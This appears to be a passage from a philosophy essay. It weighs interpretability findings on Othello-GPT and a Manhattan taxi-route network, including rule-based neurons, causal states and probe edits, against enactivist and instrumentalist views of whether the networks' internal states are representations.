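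One neuron in the second layer follows this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours", meaning they belong to the opponent of the player who moves next. The rule doesn't need to check D4 because that central square holds a disc from the start. Suppose B4, C4 and D4 are white, E4 is black, and black plays A4. The three white discs turn black. White moves next, so the discs now belong to white's opponent, and the rule correctly marks them as "yours".

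If E4 is also white, F4 is empty, and A4 is legal only because it traps a disc on a diagonal, then nothing in the row flips. The neuron fires anyway and marks three of white's discs as black's. Lin and colleagues found that the network takes longer to determine the state of the squares in such cases, though later layers usually correct the mistake.

B4 is occupied exactly when someone has played there, so the neuron can detect this from the list of moves without representing the board. A neuron in the first layer suppresses the rule unless attention has detected B4 earlier in the list. The rule applies only to these squares, so the network needs other neurons for the same arrangement elsewhere.

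In later layers, many neurons detect patterns that make a move legal, each with one empty square and one line of discs to trap. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 such patterns. They scored each neuron by F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if the neuron fires in all the right positions and no others. In the fifth to seventh layers, neurons specific to a single move detected 75.2% of the patterns with an F1 above 0.99. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 and including neurons not specific to a single move raised the figure to 90.6%.

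These percentages may be too low. A direct count gives 1,036 only if it includes 76 patterns for the four central squares, where nobody can play. Without those 76 patterns, the neurons would cover about 81% and 98% of the total.

Turning off one of these neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, and hardly affected other moves. In the last layer, turning one off raised the probability by 15%, so the neurons there seem to make their moves less likely. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because corners are never legal in the first few moves. Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the whole algorithm is "just a bag of independent heuristics", but they could not rule out a more compact algorithm alongside it.

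### How much the rules explain

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts how strongly the neuron fires from the answers to up to four successive yes-or-no questions about the state of a square, the last move, or whether a disc has just flipped. In the sixth layer, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. The other neurons may follow rules too long to express in four questions, work in groups, or do something that isn't rule-like.

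When Singh and colleagues replaced the well-explained neurons with the trees that described them, the network still chose legal moves at a high rate. When they removed those neurons instead, its performance fell sharply, especially when the neurons were in the sixth and seventh layers.

The researchers also tested more specifically whether each neuron does what its tree describes. For every playable square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They turned off the neurons whose trees respond to one of these patterns, the target. They then measured the move's probability in positions where only the target made it legal, and in positions where only the other pattern, the control, made it legal. The table gives the share of positions in which the probability collapsed.

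| Probability falls below | Target, all 60 squares | Control, all 60 squares | Target, 48 outer squares | Control, 48 outer squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| 5% of its original value | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The effect is clearly specific to the pattern, particularly away from the centre. But even on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of the target positions. The network must have other ways of detecting that the move is legal, as Singh and colleagues say.

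By Dennett's test, the rules are real patterns in the neurons' activity. A full tree has 15 questions, each chosen from 320 possible ones, and 16 predicted values. At 8 bits per value, describing the tree takes about 253 bits. If the activity follows a bell curve, a tree that explains 70% of the variation saves roughly 0.87 bits per position, so it saves more bits than it takes to describe after about 290 positions, or five games.

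### Whether the rules compete with the board

Most of these rules are about the board. The neuron for A4 changes the record of three squares, and neurons in later layers respond to squares that are empty, "mine" or "yours". Singh and colleagues gave their trees the true board as input, and the trees did about as well with probe readings instead. The rules therefore can't replace the board the way Churchland expected neuroscience to replace beliefs. They describe how the early layers compute the board and the later ones compute a move from it.

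Readers who commented on Lin and colleagues' analysis also noted that a short program can check for legal moves with a few nested loops, but the processor running it carries out a long series of checks on particular squares. If a machine made all the checks at once, the loops would not be visible in its operation. One reader suggested that a list of heuristics is still a definite algorithm if a short description can generate the list.

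The patterns for legal moves meet this condition. Listing the 960 patterns that matter takes about 11,500 bits, at about 12 bits each for the square, direction and length. The 4,000-bit program that we used earlier to encode games can generate all of them, and it also replays the flips. We don't know whether anything comparably short generates the rules for building the board.

The network also could not update the board one move at a time, as a person does, because that can take 60 steps in a row and the network has only eight layers. The finished board for one move is in a late layer, where the early layers for the next move can't read it. The network has to build each new board from half-finished information, so it makes sense to use rules that are usually right and later rules that correct them.

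The two descriptions can conflict when the network makes mistakes. Taken strictly, the board description predicts no illegal moves, but the network makes some, and Garg found that it makes them more often just after a pass. In *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves rises as the game goes on and reaches 7.1% at move 58. Fallible rules might explain these errors, but neither Lin's group nor Singh's tested whether their rules predict which illegal moves the network will give the most probability.

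The board description predicts moves very well on another kind of unusual position, the unreachable boards that Li and colleagues created by editing activations. The rules help explain this, because a neuron that checks one line of squares is unaffected by a gap between blocks of discs elsewhere, so it works as well on an unreachable board as on an ordinary one. But predicting a move from the rules would require combining the effects of thousands of neurons, many of which have no known rule. For now, the board description is better for predicting moves, even on unusual positions, and the rules are better for predicting the effect of turning off a neuron.

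This is closer to Jones's bars and Brown's finer pattern than to the two theories of Ella. Different data justify the length of each description, and someone can accept both without contradiction.

### A minimal description that is unique

The best argument against indeterminacy comes from a mathematical theory of patterns in random processes. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) say Dennett was the first they know of to make error-tolerant predictors central to an account of patterns. But while Dennett considered one set of data at a time, such as a single frame of dots, they consider a process that could produce many different sequences. They ask what someone needs to remember about the past to predict the future.

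Their answer is to group together all histories that leave the future equally open. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ belong to the same predictive state, which they call a causal state, if

$$P(\text{future} \mid h) = P(\text{future} \mid h')$$

for every possible future, of any length. Take a process that repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random digit. Once an observer knows which of the three places in the cycle comes next, the rest of the past is useless. Endlessly many histories therefore fall into just three predictive states.

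If someone sorts the histories differently, and one of the new states mixes histories from two predictive states, its forecast averages two different forecasts and is less certain than they were. For example, merging the state before the 0 with the state before the 1 turns two certain predictions into a guess. A rival description that predicts as well as possible can therefore differ only by splitting predictive states into smaller ones.

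Shalizi and Crutchfield measure the complexity of a set of states by the average number of bits needed to record the current one,

$$C = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of being in state $i$. Splitting a state never lowers this number. They prove that if a rival predicts as well as the predictive states and is no more complex, it is the same set of states under other names. The only exceptions are histories with zero probability. *What Is a Macrostate?* puts the result another way: the predictive states are the coarsest possible grouping that loses nothing useful for prediction.

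This result seems to threaten Dennett's claim about Ella. Two theories that predicted her behaviour as well as anything could, and as compactly as possible, would sort her past in the same way and make the same predictions. Before the proof existed, Shalizi wrote in his Bactra Review piece on *Brainchildren* that Quine was "saved for another day" because there was no such proof. In a later addendum he reports the proof but declines to say what it implies for Quine or Dennett.

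The theorem does not rule out Dennett's view, because it covers only the best possible predictors and both of Ella's interpreters make mistakes. Suppose the past settles two independent yes-or-no facts, and each future event depends on one of them, with both facts mattering equally often. Someone who can remember only one fact may choose either. The two resulting theories are equally short and accurate, but they succeed on different occasions. A longer theory that kept both facts would be more accurate, but Dennett's interpreters had agreed to ignore some details for the sake of simplicity.

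### Why the predictive states of Othello are positions

In the random games, a program picks each move from the legal ones with equal probability. The position and the player to move determine which moves are legal, and together with the chosen move they determine the next position. Two histories that reach the same position with the same player to move therefore have the same distribution of futures, so they belong to the same predictive state.

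Different positions must also have different futures, and there are exceptions. If H8 is the only empty square, only discs in line with it can affect what happens next. B3 is not in line with H8, so the colour of its disc no longer matters, and two positions that differ only there are in the same predictive state. Earlier in the game, almost any disc may help decide some later flip, so the position is a good approximation to the minimal description.

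Colour is another exception. If we swap the colours of all the discs and also swap the player to move, the probability of every sequence of squares stays the same, because the record of moves doesn't include colours. Strictly, the minimal description records which discs belong to the player to move, rather than which are black. Linear probes also get their best results with this "mine" and "yours" coding.

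### From the games to the network

The theorem is about the process that produces the games, and a network trained on those games need not contain the same states. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that their states are minimal only for predicting the whole future. To predict just the next move, one could merge all positions that have the same legal moves, and Othello-GPT is trained only to predict the next move. A machine that carried forward only its current state would still need the finer distinctions to predict later moves. But Othello-GPT has access to the whole list of moves at every turn, so in principle it could work out the legal moves from scratch each time.

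Even perfect predictions would not determine how the network works internally. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* distinguishes the classes of histories that a predictor treats alike from the states used in a particular representation of that predictor. Two networks with identical predictions group histories into the same classes, though one might use a board and the other an enormous lookup table. The theorem also doesn't imply that a network should store a position square by square, in a form that lets researchers edit one disc at a time.

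The theorem also doesn't cover histories with zero probability, such as a game with an illegal move, which researchers can easily give to a network. Cao and colleagues measured how far Othello-GPT's activations shifted from one move to the next, and compared the shifts before and after each move. With no training on examples of illegal moves, this score ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The activations do react to illegal moves, but neither the theorem nor the rules of Othello implies how they should react.

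### Evidence from inside networks

Whether networks keep distinctions that don't affect the next prediction is a question for experiment. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small networks on sequences from sources with a few hidden states. Someone who sees only the sequence can't always tell which hidden state the source is in. The best they can do is to keep a list of probabilities, $\eta$, and update it after each symbol $x$:

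$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

$T^{(x)}$ holds the probability of each change of hidden state occurring together with the symbol $x$, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to one. For one source with three hidden states, these lists of probabilities form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Shai and colleagues used a linear map to find the same fractal in the network's 64 activations. When they randomly reassigned the lists to different sets of activations and fitted the map again, every point landed in the middle of the triangle.

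Another source, more relevant to Othello, produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. The first digit doesn't help predict the second, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but it is needed to predict the third. The network kept such distinctions even when they mattered only for later predictions. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between the ideal lists ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched distances between next-symbol predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$).

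This is good evidence that training on the next item can produce states suited to predicting further ahead. The evidence is limited because the sources had at most five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks used what the map recovered. They also mention a hand-built network that solves the three-digit task perfectly without storing the lists in a linear form, so perfect prediction doesn't require the linear format that training produced.

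In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) asked why an Othello network tracks squares that have no effect on the next legal moves. They separated three influences on the weights during training. For these squares, the benefit to the next prediction was indistinguishable from zero. The benefit to later predictions, which draw on earlier activations through attention, was positive. So was the effect of using the same weights at every turn, which makes a feature that helps at one turn also appear at others. Probes decoded these squares better than chance but less accurately than squares that affect the next move.

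The network therefore falls between the two groupings. It keeps more information than the next move requires, but it represents some parts of the position better than others. This fits Vafa and colleagues' finding that networks often confuse positions that have the same legal moves.

A network might also contain two different records of the board, and it would then be unclear which one "the board" refers to. Singh and colleagues looked for a second record. They trained linear probes that read the squares with 99.4% accuracy, removed the directions those probes used, and trained new ones. Accuracy fell to 33%, and they concluded that the representation is unique. The result is evidence against a second linear copy, but it can't rule out a nonlinear one. The 33% figure is also odd, because a probe that always answered "empty" would be right more often than that, unless the score gives the three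 states equal weight.

Separately trained networks could still represent the board in different ways. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. For pairs of models, they fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and measured how closely the directions agreed. Similarity ranged from 69% to 97%, where 100% means identical directions. They regard this as stronger evidence for a shared representation of the board than probes had provided.

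The comparison is weaker than it looks because Yuan and Søgaard compared versions of the models trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, those versions chose illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time, whereas all seven models did so less than 0.1% of the time when trained on the full set. Models that play so badly can hardly share an accurate representation of the board. They may resemble one another because they all track which squares players have used, or how far the game has gone.

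Fitting a map also creates some similarity by itself. Chawla and colleagues found that even random sets of directions reached a similarity of 0.68 after they rotated one set to match the other. Their baseline is for probe directions in a network of a particular size, so it doesn't apply exactly to other comparisons, but it makes scores around 70% or 80% hard to interpret without a similar control.

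Their own result is much clearer. They trained one network on ordinary Othello and on a version with the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The probe directions for the two versions were unrelated at first, with a similarity of about 0.03, but reached 0.98 after a rotation. When they applied the same rotation to the network's activations for ordinary games, at any layer but the last, the network predicted the right moves under the scrambled names. It had evidently learned one representation of the board for both sets of names. Sharing a representation saves space within one network, but this doesn't push separately trained networks toward the same representation.

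## What an enactivist can accept

Radical enactivists can accept nearly every finding about Othello-GPT. They can agree that the network contains a set of states that mirrors the board, that a small probe can read it, and that editing it changes the predicted moves as the rules require. They deny only that any of these states is true or false of the board. The easiest way to judge whether this denial matters is to try to explain the network without the word "represents".

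### The hard problem of content

Hutto, Kirchhoff and Myin (2014) write in *Extensive enactivism* that a state with content has a condition under which it represents correctly. The sentence "Snow is white" has content in this sense. Hutto and Myin's "hard problem of content" is to explain, in terms a natural scientist could accept, how a physical state could have such a condition. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* they review the existing theories and conclude that none succeeds.

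Some of these theories start from covariation. Smoke covaries with fire, so someone who sees smoke can predict a fire. When a smoke machine fills a stage, the audience may wrongly think there is a fire, but the smoke itself isn't mistaken. *An Enactive-Ecological Approach to Information and Uncertainty* adds that an observer who knows how a system's inner activity covaries with its surroundings can predict the surroundings from the activity. A probe on Othello-GPT does this. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg find that accounts of mental models in cognitive science all involve a function from neural activity to some aspect of the world. An enactivist can accept any such function as a description of covariation.

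The internal states that track the board in Othello-GPT covary with it, but later layers also use them, and training kept them because they improved the network's predictions. Hutto and Myin can accept this too, since their theory, teleosemiotics, allows signs to guide responses without having content. If the state that tracks D4 takes the wrong value, a realist says that it misrepresents the square, while an enactivist says that it has malfunctioned, like a stuck valve, but isn't false.

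Miłkowski (2015) replies in *The Hard Problem of Content* that philosophers solved the problem long ago, with theories that rely on more than covariation. He also accuses Hutto and Myin of a double standard, because they demand more of inner states than of sentences. He argues that consistency would require them to grant content to both or deny it to both.

### Content as a product of shared practices

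Hutto and Myin answer that sentences, unlike inner states, belong to a public practice. On their account, content arises when people begin to make claims that others can assess as true or false. They developed this view in *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), which a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* places among the approaches that reject the core assumptions of the computational tradition.

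In *A twofold tale of one mind*, Myin and van den Herik (2020) give the example of a toddler who copies a chess player's hand movements. The player checkmates an opponent and the toddler doesn't, because the player's movement is a move in a practice with rules, which the player has learned over time. Myin and van den Herik say this difference depends on context and history, not on whether either has chess-related representations in the head. Similarly, raising an arm can be a vote in a meeting and mean nothing elsewhere.

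On this account, the sentence "D4 is black" in a researcher's notes has content, but the activations it describes do not. Even the network's outputs count as legal or illegal moves only because people who know Othello treat them that way.

The comparison with the toddler is incomplete, because a child who only copied movements could not find a legal move in a new position. Othello-GPT does so reliably, even after researchers edit its internal board state to one that no game can reach. An enactivist can call this a skill, but the skill still needs an explanation, and the internal board states provide much of it. So an enactivist should not dismiss these states as irrelevant, since they can be essential to the skill and still have no content.

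Heras-Escribano (2025) also argues, in *Radical Enactivism and the Neo-Pragmatist Problem of the Origins of Content*, that the appeal to social practice raises a problem about where content comes from, and tries to solve it within the same tradition by combining ecological psychology with social norms that do not describe anything.

*The Sensation Modulating Network* (2026) uses a different criterion for content. It proposes an embodied architecture with an internal estimate that covaries with the world, but denies that the estimate has content, on the grounds that content requires parts that can recombine systematically, as words do in sentences. Othello-GPT's board is a fairly good candidate for content by this standard, since its squares can take on combinations that never occurred in training. Hutto and Myin would not be persuaded, because a state made of recombinable parts may still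 have no condition under which it is true.

### The steam engine's governor

Chemero (2000), in *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance*, separates two claims that opponents of representation often conflate. The ontological claim is that a system contains no representations, and the epistemological claim is that our best explanations of the system need not mention any. Using a function-based definition of representation, Chemero finds reason to think the ontological claim is false, at least given the assumptions that define the debate, but argues that the epistemological claim might be true.

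The standard example in this debate is James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms that carry metal balls. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward, and a linkage narrows the steam valve until the engine slows. When the engine slows too much, the arms drop and the valve opens. If $\theta$ is the angle of the arms from the vertical and $\omega$ is the engine's speed, the arms move according to

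$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\theta\,\sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\,\frac{d\theta}{dt},$$

where $n$ is the gearing between engine and spindle, $g$ is gravity, $l$ is the length of the arms and $r$ is a friction constant.

At a steady speed, the arms settle where $\cos\theta = g/(l\,n^2\omega^2)$. With half-metre arms, the angle is about 60° when the spindle turns once a second and about 66° when it turns 10% faster. Anyone can therefore calculate the speed from the arm angle, much as a probe decodes a square from activations. The arms would also pass an intervention test. Lifting them by hand from 60° to 66° would narrow the valve as though the engine were running fast, and the engine would slow down.

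In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that the angle of the arms nevertheless does not represent the engine's speed. Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, answers four of van Gelder's arguments:

- Standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that the word doesn't matter. The explanation works only if we understand that the angle stands in for the speed, which cannot operate the valve directly.
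- A correlation is not enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, and adds that a representation needs a user. Here the valve is the user, and Watt put in the arms so that it could use them.
- The angle and the speed don't even correlate properly, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed changes. Bechtel treats the lag as partial misrepresentation. He cites Ruth Millikan's view that something can represent even if it is never accurate, so that the alarm on a radiation detector would still represent leaks if it had only ever gone off by mistake.
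- The arms and the engine continuously determine each other, a relation that van Gelder thinks is too subtle for the notion of representation. Bechtel sees no reason why one thing can't stand in for another while the two affect each other.

Bechtel's replies are good, but they require little of a representation. If the arms of a governor represent something, then the claim that Othello-GPT represents a board means little more than that it has states with a certain function.

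Van Gelder's arguments are also weaker when applied to Othello-GPT. Within a single prediction, influence runs one way, from the moves to the board states to the output. Van Gelder contrasts Watt's governor with an imagined computer that measures the speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. Othello-GPT is closer to that computer, since it has many separately adjustable values that later layers combine. An enactivist who thinks van Gelder was right about the governor needs a further argument about Othello-GPT's board states.

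### One edit explained twice

The board states would probably count as representations by Chemero's functional standard, since training selected them and later layers use them. That leaves the epistemological claim, which we can test by explaining one edit both with and without the word "represents".

Suppose a game opens with black playing D3 and white playing E3. White now holds E3, E4 and E5, and black holds D3, D4 and D5. It is black's turn, and the legal moves are F2, F3, F4, F5 and F6. A researcher then edits the activations so that the probes read E4 as black.

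The representational explanation is that the network represented E4 as white before the edit and represents it as black afterwards. With E4 black, a disc on F4 would trap nothing, while a disc on E2 would trap the white disc on E3, and one on E6 would trap the white disc on E5. The network therefore stops predicting F4 and starts predicting E2 and E6.

The other explanation uses only state variables and their effects. The activations have 64 adjustable components, each close to 0, 1 or 2. For each component, a fixed table lists up to eight sequences of other components. A component's output is high if its value is 0 and at least one of its sequences starts with one or more 1s followed by a 2. The edit changes component 29 from 1 to 2. One of component 30's sequences used to start 1, 2 and now starts 2, 2. None of its other sequences qualifies, so its output falls. For components 13 and 45,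 a sequence that used to start 1, 1, 1, 0 now starts 1, 2, so their outputs rise.

Components 30, 13 and 45 correspond to F4, E2 and E6, counting along the rows from A1, so the two explanations make the same prediction. They would also predict the same error, an illegal E2, if component 29 had the value 2 without any edit. The error would be a misrepresentation of E4 in one explanation, and a difference from the value that replaying the moves gives in the other. Both explanations also imply that the network could build on the states it already has if it had to learn to count discs.

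The second explanation is longer because it has to include the table and the rule, while the first relies on the reader's knowledge of Othello. But an enactivist can rely on that knowledge too, and say only that the 64 components covary with the squares of an Othello board and that later layers use them according to the rules. This version is about as short as the representational one and doesn't mention truth. Baker and colleagues' term "internal state", which they use for anything that may or may not turn out to be a representation, suits this version well.

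Researchers could have found the components without looking for a representation of the board, because to train a probe they only needed to suspect that something in the activations covaried with the board. The epistemological claim therefore seems to hold for Othello-GPT, in that an explanation that leaves out content loses no predictions. An explanation that also left out the board would lose predictions, because without the table and the rule it would be only a list of past edits and their effects.

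A realist can reply that the enactivist still accepts representation without calling it that. If a state covaries with a square, guides moves that depend on that square, and exists because it does so, that may be all representation is in a system this simple.

### What makes a position wrong

The taxi network makes this reply more tempting, because it is natural to say that the network gets lost. Late in a long ride, it may produce a turn that is legal only at another intersection. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that the network's internal structure matches the city's and that the network uses this match, which would meet two conditions philosophers have proposed for representing the world.

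The taxi is imaginary, so its "true position" is the intersection reached by following the turns on a map of Manhattan from the starting point. The researchers can make this comparison, but the network's input contains only the start, the destination and the turns so far. After an illegal turn there is no true position, because no street goes that way.

The legality of the next turn can't be the standard, because it doesn't reliably show whether the network has the right position. The network often makes a legal turn while the wrong intersection has the strongest signal, and then recovers its position. In about 24% of the illegal turns that Beckmann and colleagues analysed, the right intersection has the strongest signal, but weaker signals from other intersections cause the mistake.

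The recoveries need not mean that the network applies a standard of its own, just as a governor's return to its usual speed after a disturbance does not mean that it has noticed a mistake. The network computes its position largely from its records of earlier positions, so a brief slip tends to disappear. This process brings the current position into line with the earlier records whether or not they are correct. If someone shifted all of them consistently to another part of town, the network would presumably continue from the new location.

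The best candidate for a standard is Bechtel's, a function for a user. Later layers use the position signal to choose turns, and training favoured signals that matched the taxi's intersection because they made those turns more predictable. This standard doesn't depend on what any researcher thinks. Strengthening the correct signal also kept more of the difficult rides on real streets, which is direct evidence that the match matters. This goes some way towards providing the evidence Williams asked for, that a system succeeds because its internal structure matches something.

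An enactivist can accept all of this as a standard of working properly. The remaining dispute is whether it is also a standard of truth, and on this point the enactivist has a reasonable argument. The signal's function might be to track which intersection the taxi is at, or to track which sequences of turns are open to it. If every intersection allows a different set of sequences, each set corresponds to exactly one intersection, so training could not have favoured either function over the other. A realist has to choose between these two contents or say that the choice doesn't matter. Perhaps it doesn't, since the same cases are errors on both, but then the claim that the signal has one definite content adds nothing to the explanation of the errors.

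So position errors are real failures, by a standard that researchers did not invent. Calling them misrepresentations adds a claim about truth, and it is hard to see what further experiment on the network could test that claim.

### Places sorted by what one can do there

The taxi network also stores intersections with the same legal turns close together, which Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. "Affordance" is the psychologist James Gibson's term for an action that an environment makes possible for a creature. An enactivist might take this packing as evidence that the network sorts places by what it can do there and doesn't need a map.

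The sorting is too coarse to support this conclusion. Identifying one of the 4,516 intersections takes about 12.1 bits, while identifying which of the 104 groups it belongs to takes at most 6.7. The network's activations nearly always identify the intersection, so they carry at least 5.4 bits about the taxi's location beyond the list of legal turns. The network needs some of this extra information because two intersections with the same exits can lie in different directions from the goal.

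An enactivist can answer that even when two intersections have the same exits, some longer sequence of turns will usually be possible from one but not the other. The full set of routes a place affords can then identify it as precisely as its position on a map does. This is a good answer, but it removes the contrast that made the finding attractive, because anyone who knew every sequence of turns possible from every intersection would know the street plan.

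The activations also contain what looks like pure covariation. Beckmann and colleagues fitted a linear readout to predict the latitude and longitude of intersections, and it accounted for 98.8% of the variation in each for intersections left out of the fitting. They say they have not shown that the network uses this layout. Until someone shows that it does, realists and enactivists can agree that the coordinates covary with the city without claiming anything more.

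### The instrumentalism that fits, and the ones that don't

An enactivist can therefore accept a fairly precise form of instrumentalism about networks. On this view, statements about what the activations covary with, how training shaped them and what later layers do with them are literally true. "The network represents E4 as black" is useful shorthand for a set of such statements, and no further fact about the network makes it true or false.

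Egan's theory comes close to this, but enactivists can't accept all of it. They can agree with her that "black disc on E4" is a gloss for people who know the game. But as Mace and Roskies describe it, her theory proper still contains vehicles of representation, and she takes these to have mathematical content. Hutto and colleagues hold that without content there are no vehicles of content. They would have to say that the researcher uses an array of 64 numbers to describe the network's arithmetic, and that the activations don't stand for the numbers. Enactivists can accept the physical structure that Egan points to, but they need a name for it other than "vehicle".

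In his version, Dennett concedes too much for a different reason. He counts a description in terms of beliefs or representations as true of a real pattern if it is the most practical way to compress the data. An enactivist can agree that the pattern is real but reject the inference to content, because a description in terms of covariation and use compresses the same data about equally well. The enactivist would have a problem only if the representational description predicted something that the other did not, and in the case of E4 it did not.

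Extending the instrumentalism to people would also be a mistake. Myin and van den Herik reject the view, held by some enactivists, that no cognition has content. They need researchers' statements about the board to be true or false, because otherwise the shorthand would have nothing to abbreviate.

*Radicalizing Enactivism? Not Yet…* objects that Hutto and Myin merely reinterpret the representations of cognitive science as meaningless signs, much as Stephen Stich's syntactic theory of mind did in the 1980s, and that enactivism plays no part in their argument. This objection is largely fair for artificial networks, because the positive part of the theory concerns living things. *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* quotes the view that directedness towards an object is an attitude of the whole organism, expressed in its behaviour. Othello-GPT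 is not an organism, so an enactivist has no reason to credit it even with this more basic kind of directedness. The main part of the theory that applies to networks is the argument that covariation and function together are not enough for content.

### "A representation without a practice"

*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, July 2026) also holds that content needs a practice, and applies the idea to world models in general. It draws on Wittgenstein's argument that following a rule is more than producing outputs that fit it. Nothing about an isolated system determines what would count as applying the rule correctly in a new case. That takes a community whose members can correct one another. Fenoglio adds Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to take on a commitment that others can challenge and hold the speaker accountable for. When people use a language model, only the people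 do any of this. They judge whether an output is correct, and they answer for the consequences of relying on it.

Some researchers expect richer world models to supply what language models lack. Yann LeCun wants systems to learn these models from observation, and Ben Goertzel wants to build them partly from explicit symbols. Fenoglio thinks both are mistaken because a world model is "a representation without a practice", and adding detail only gives people a more elaborate artefact to interpret.

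Fenoglio considers an objection based on JEPA, LeCun's proposed architecture. JEPA is designed to discard detail it cannot predict and keep what is relevant to the task, which sounds like the local, practical kind of meaning that Wittgenstein described. Fenoglio replies that the designers fix what is relevant when they set the system's goals and cost functions, and that nothing in the system decides which details should be discarded.

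A realist has a strong answer to part of this. The taxi network was using its map when the researchers who studied it had concluded that it had no coherent one. Later layers depended on the map without any human interpreting it, which counts against Fenoglio's claim that a world model's significance depends entirely on human interpretation. The point about designers is also weaker than it seems. Researchers chose the task of predicting the next turn, but the network learned in training to keep track of intersections and group them by their exits, without being told to. Similarly, Watt chose the governor's purpose, but its arms work whether or not anyone observes them.

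Fenoglio can reply that all this concerns causes, whereas meaning depends on having a standing in a practice. No behaviour could prove that a system has this standing, which Fenoglio says is deliberate. Fenoglio leaves open whether artificial systems could acquire it under future institutions. Because behaviour can't settle the question, no result from probes or edits could refute the argument, but the argument can't count against those results either. It may be right about who is answerable for a chatbot's assertions even if the taxi network's map explains its turns.

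Hutto and Myin could not use Fenoglio's phrase unchanged. If content requires a practice, a world model without a practice is not a representation in their sense. Fenoglio follows Brandom in holding that a practice confers the status of representation. But then the taxi network's map would presumably have become a representation only when Beckmann and colleagues decoded it in 2026, although nothing in the network had changed.
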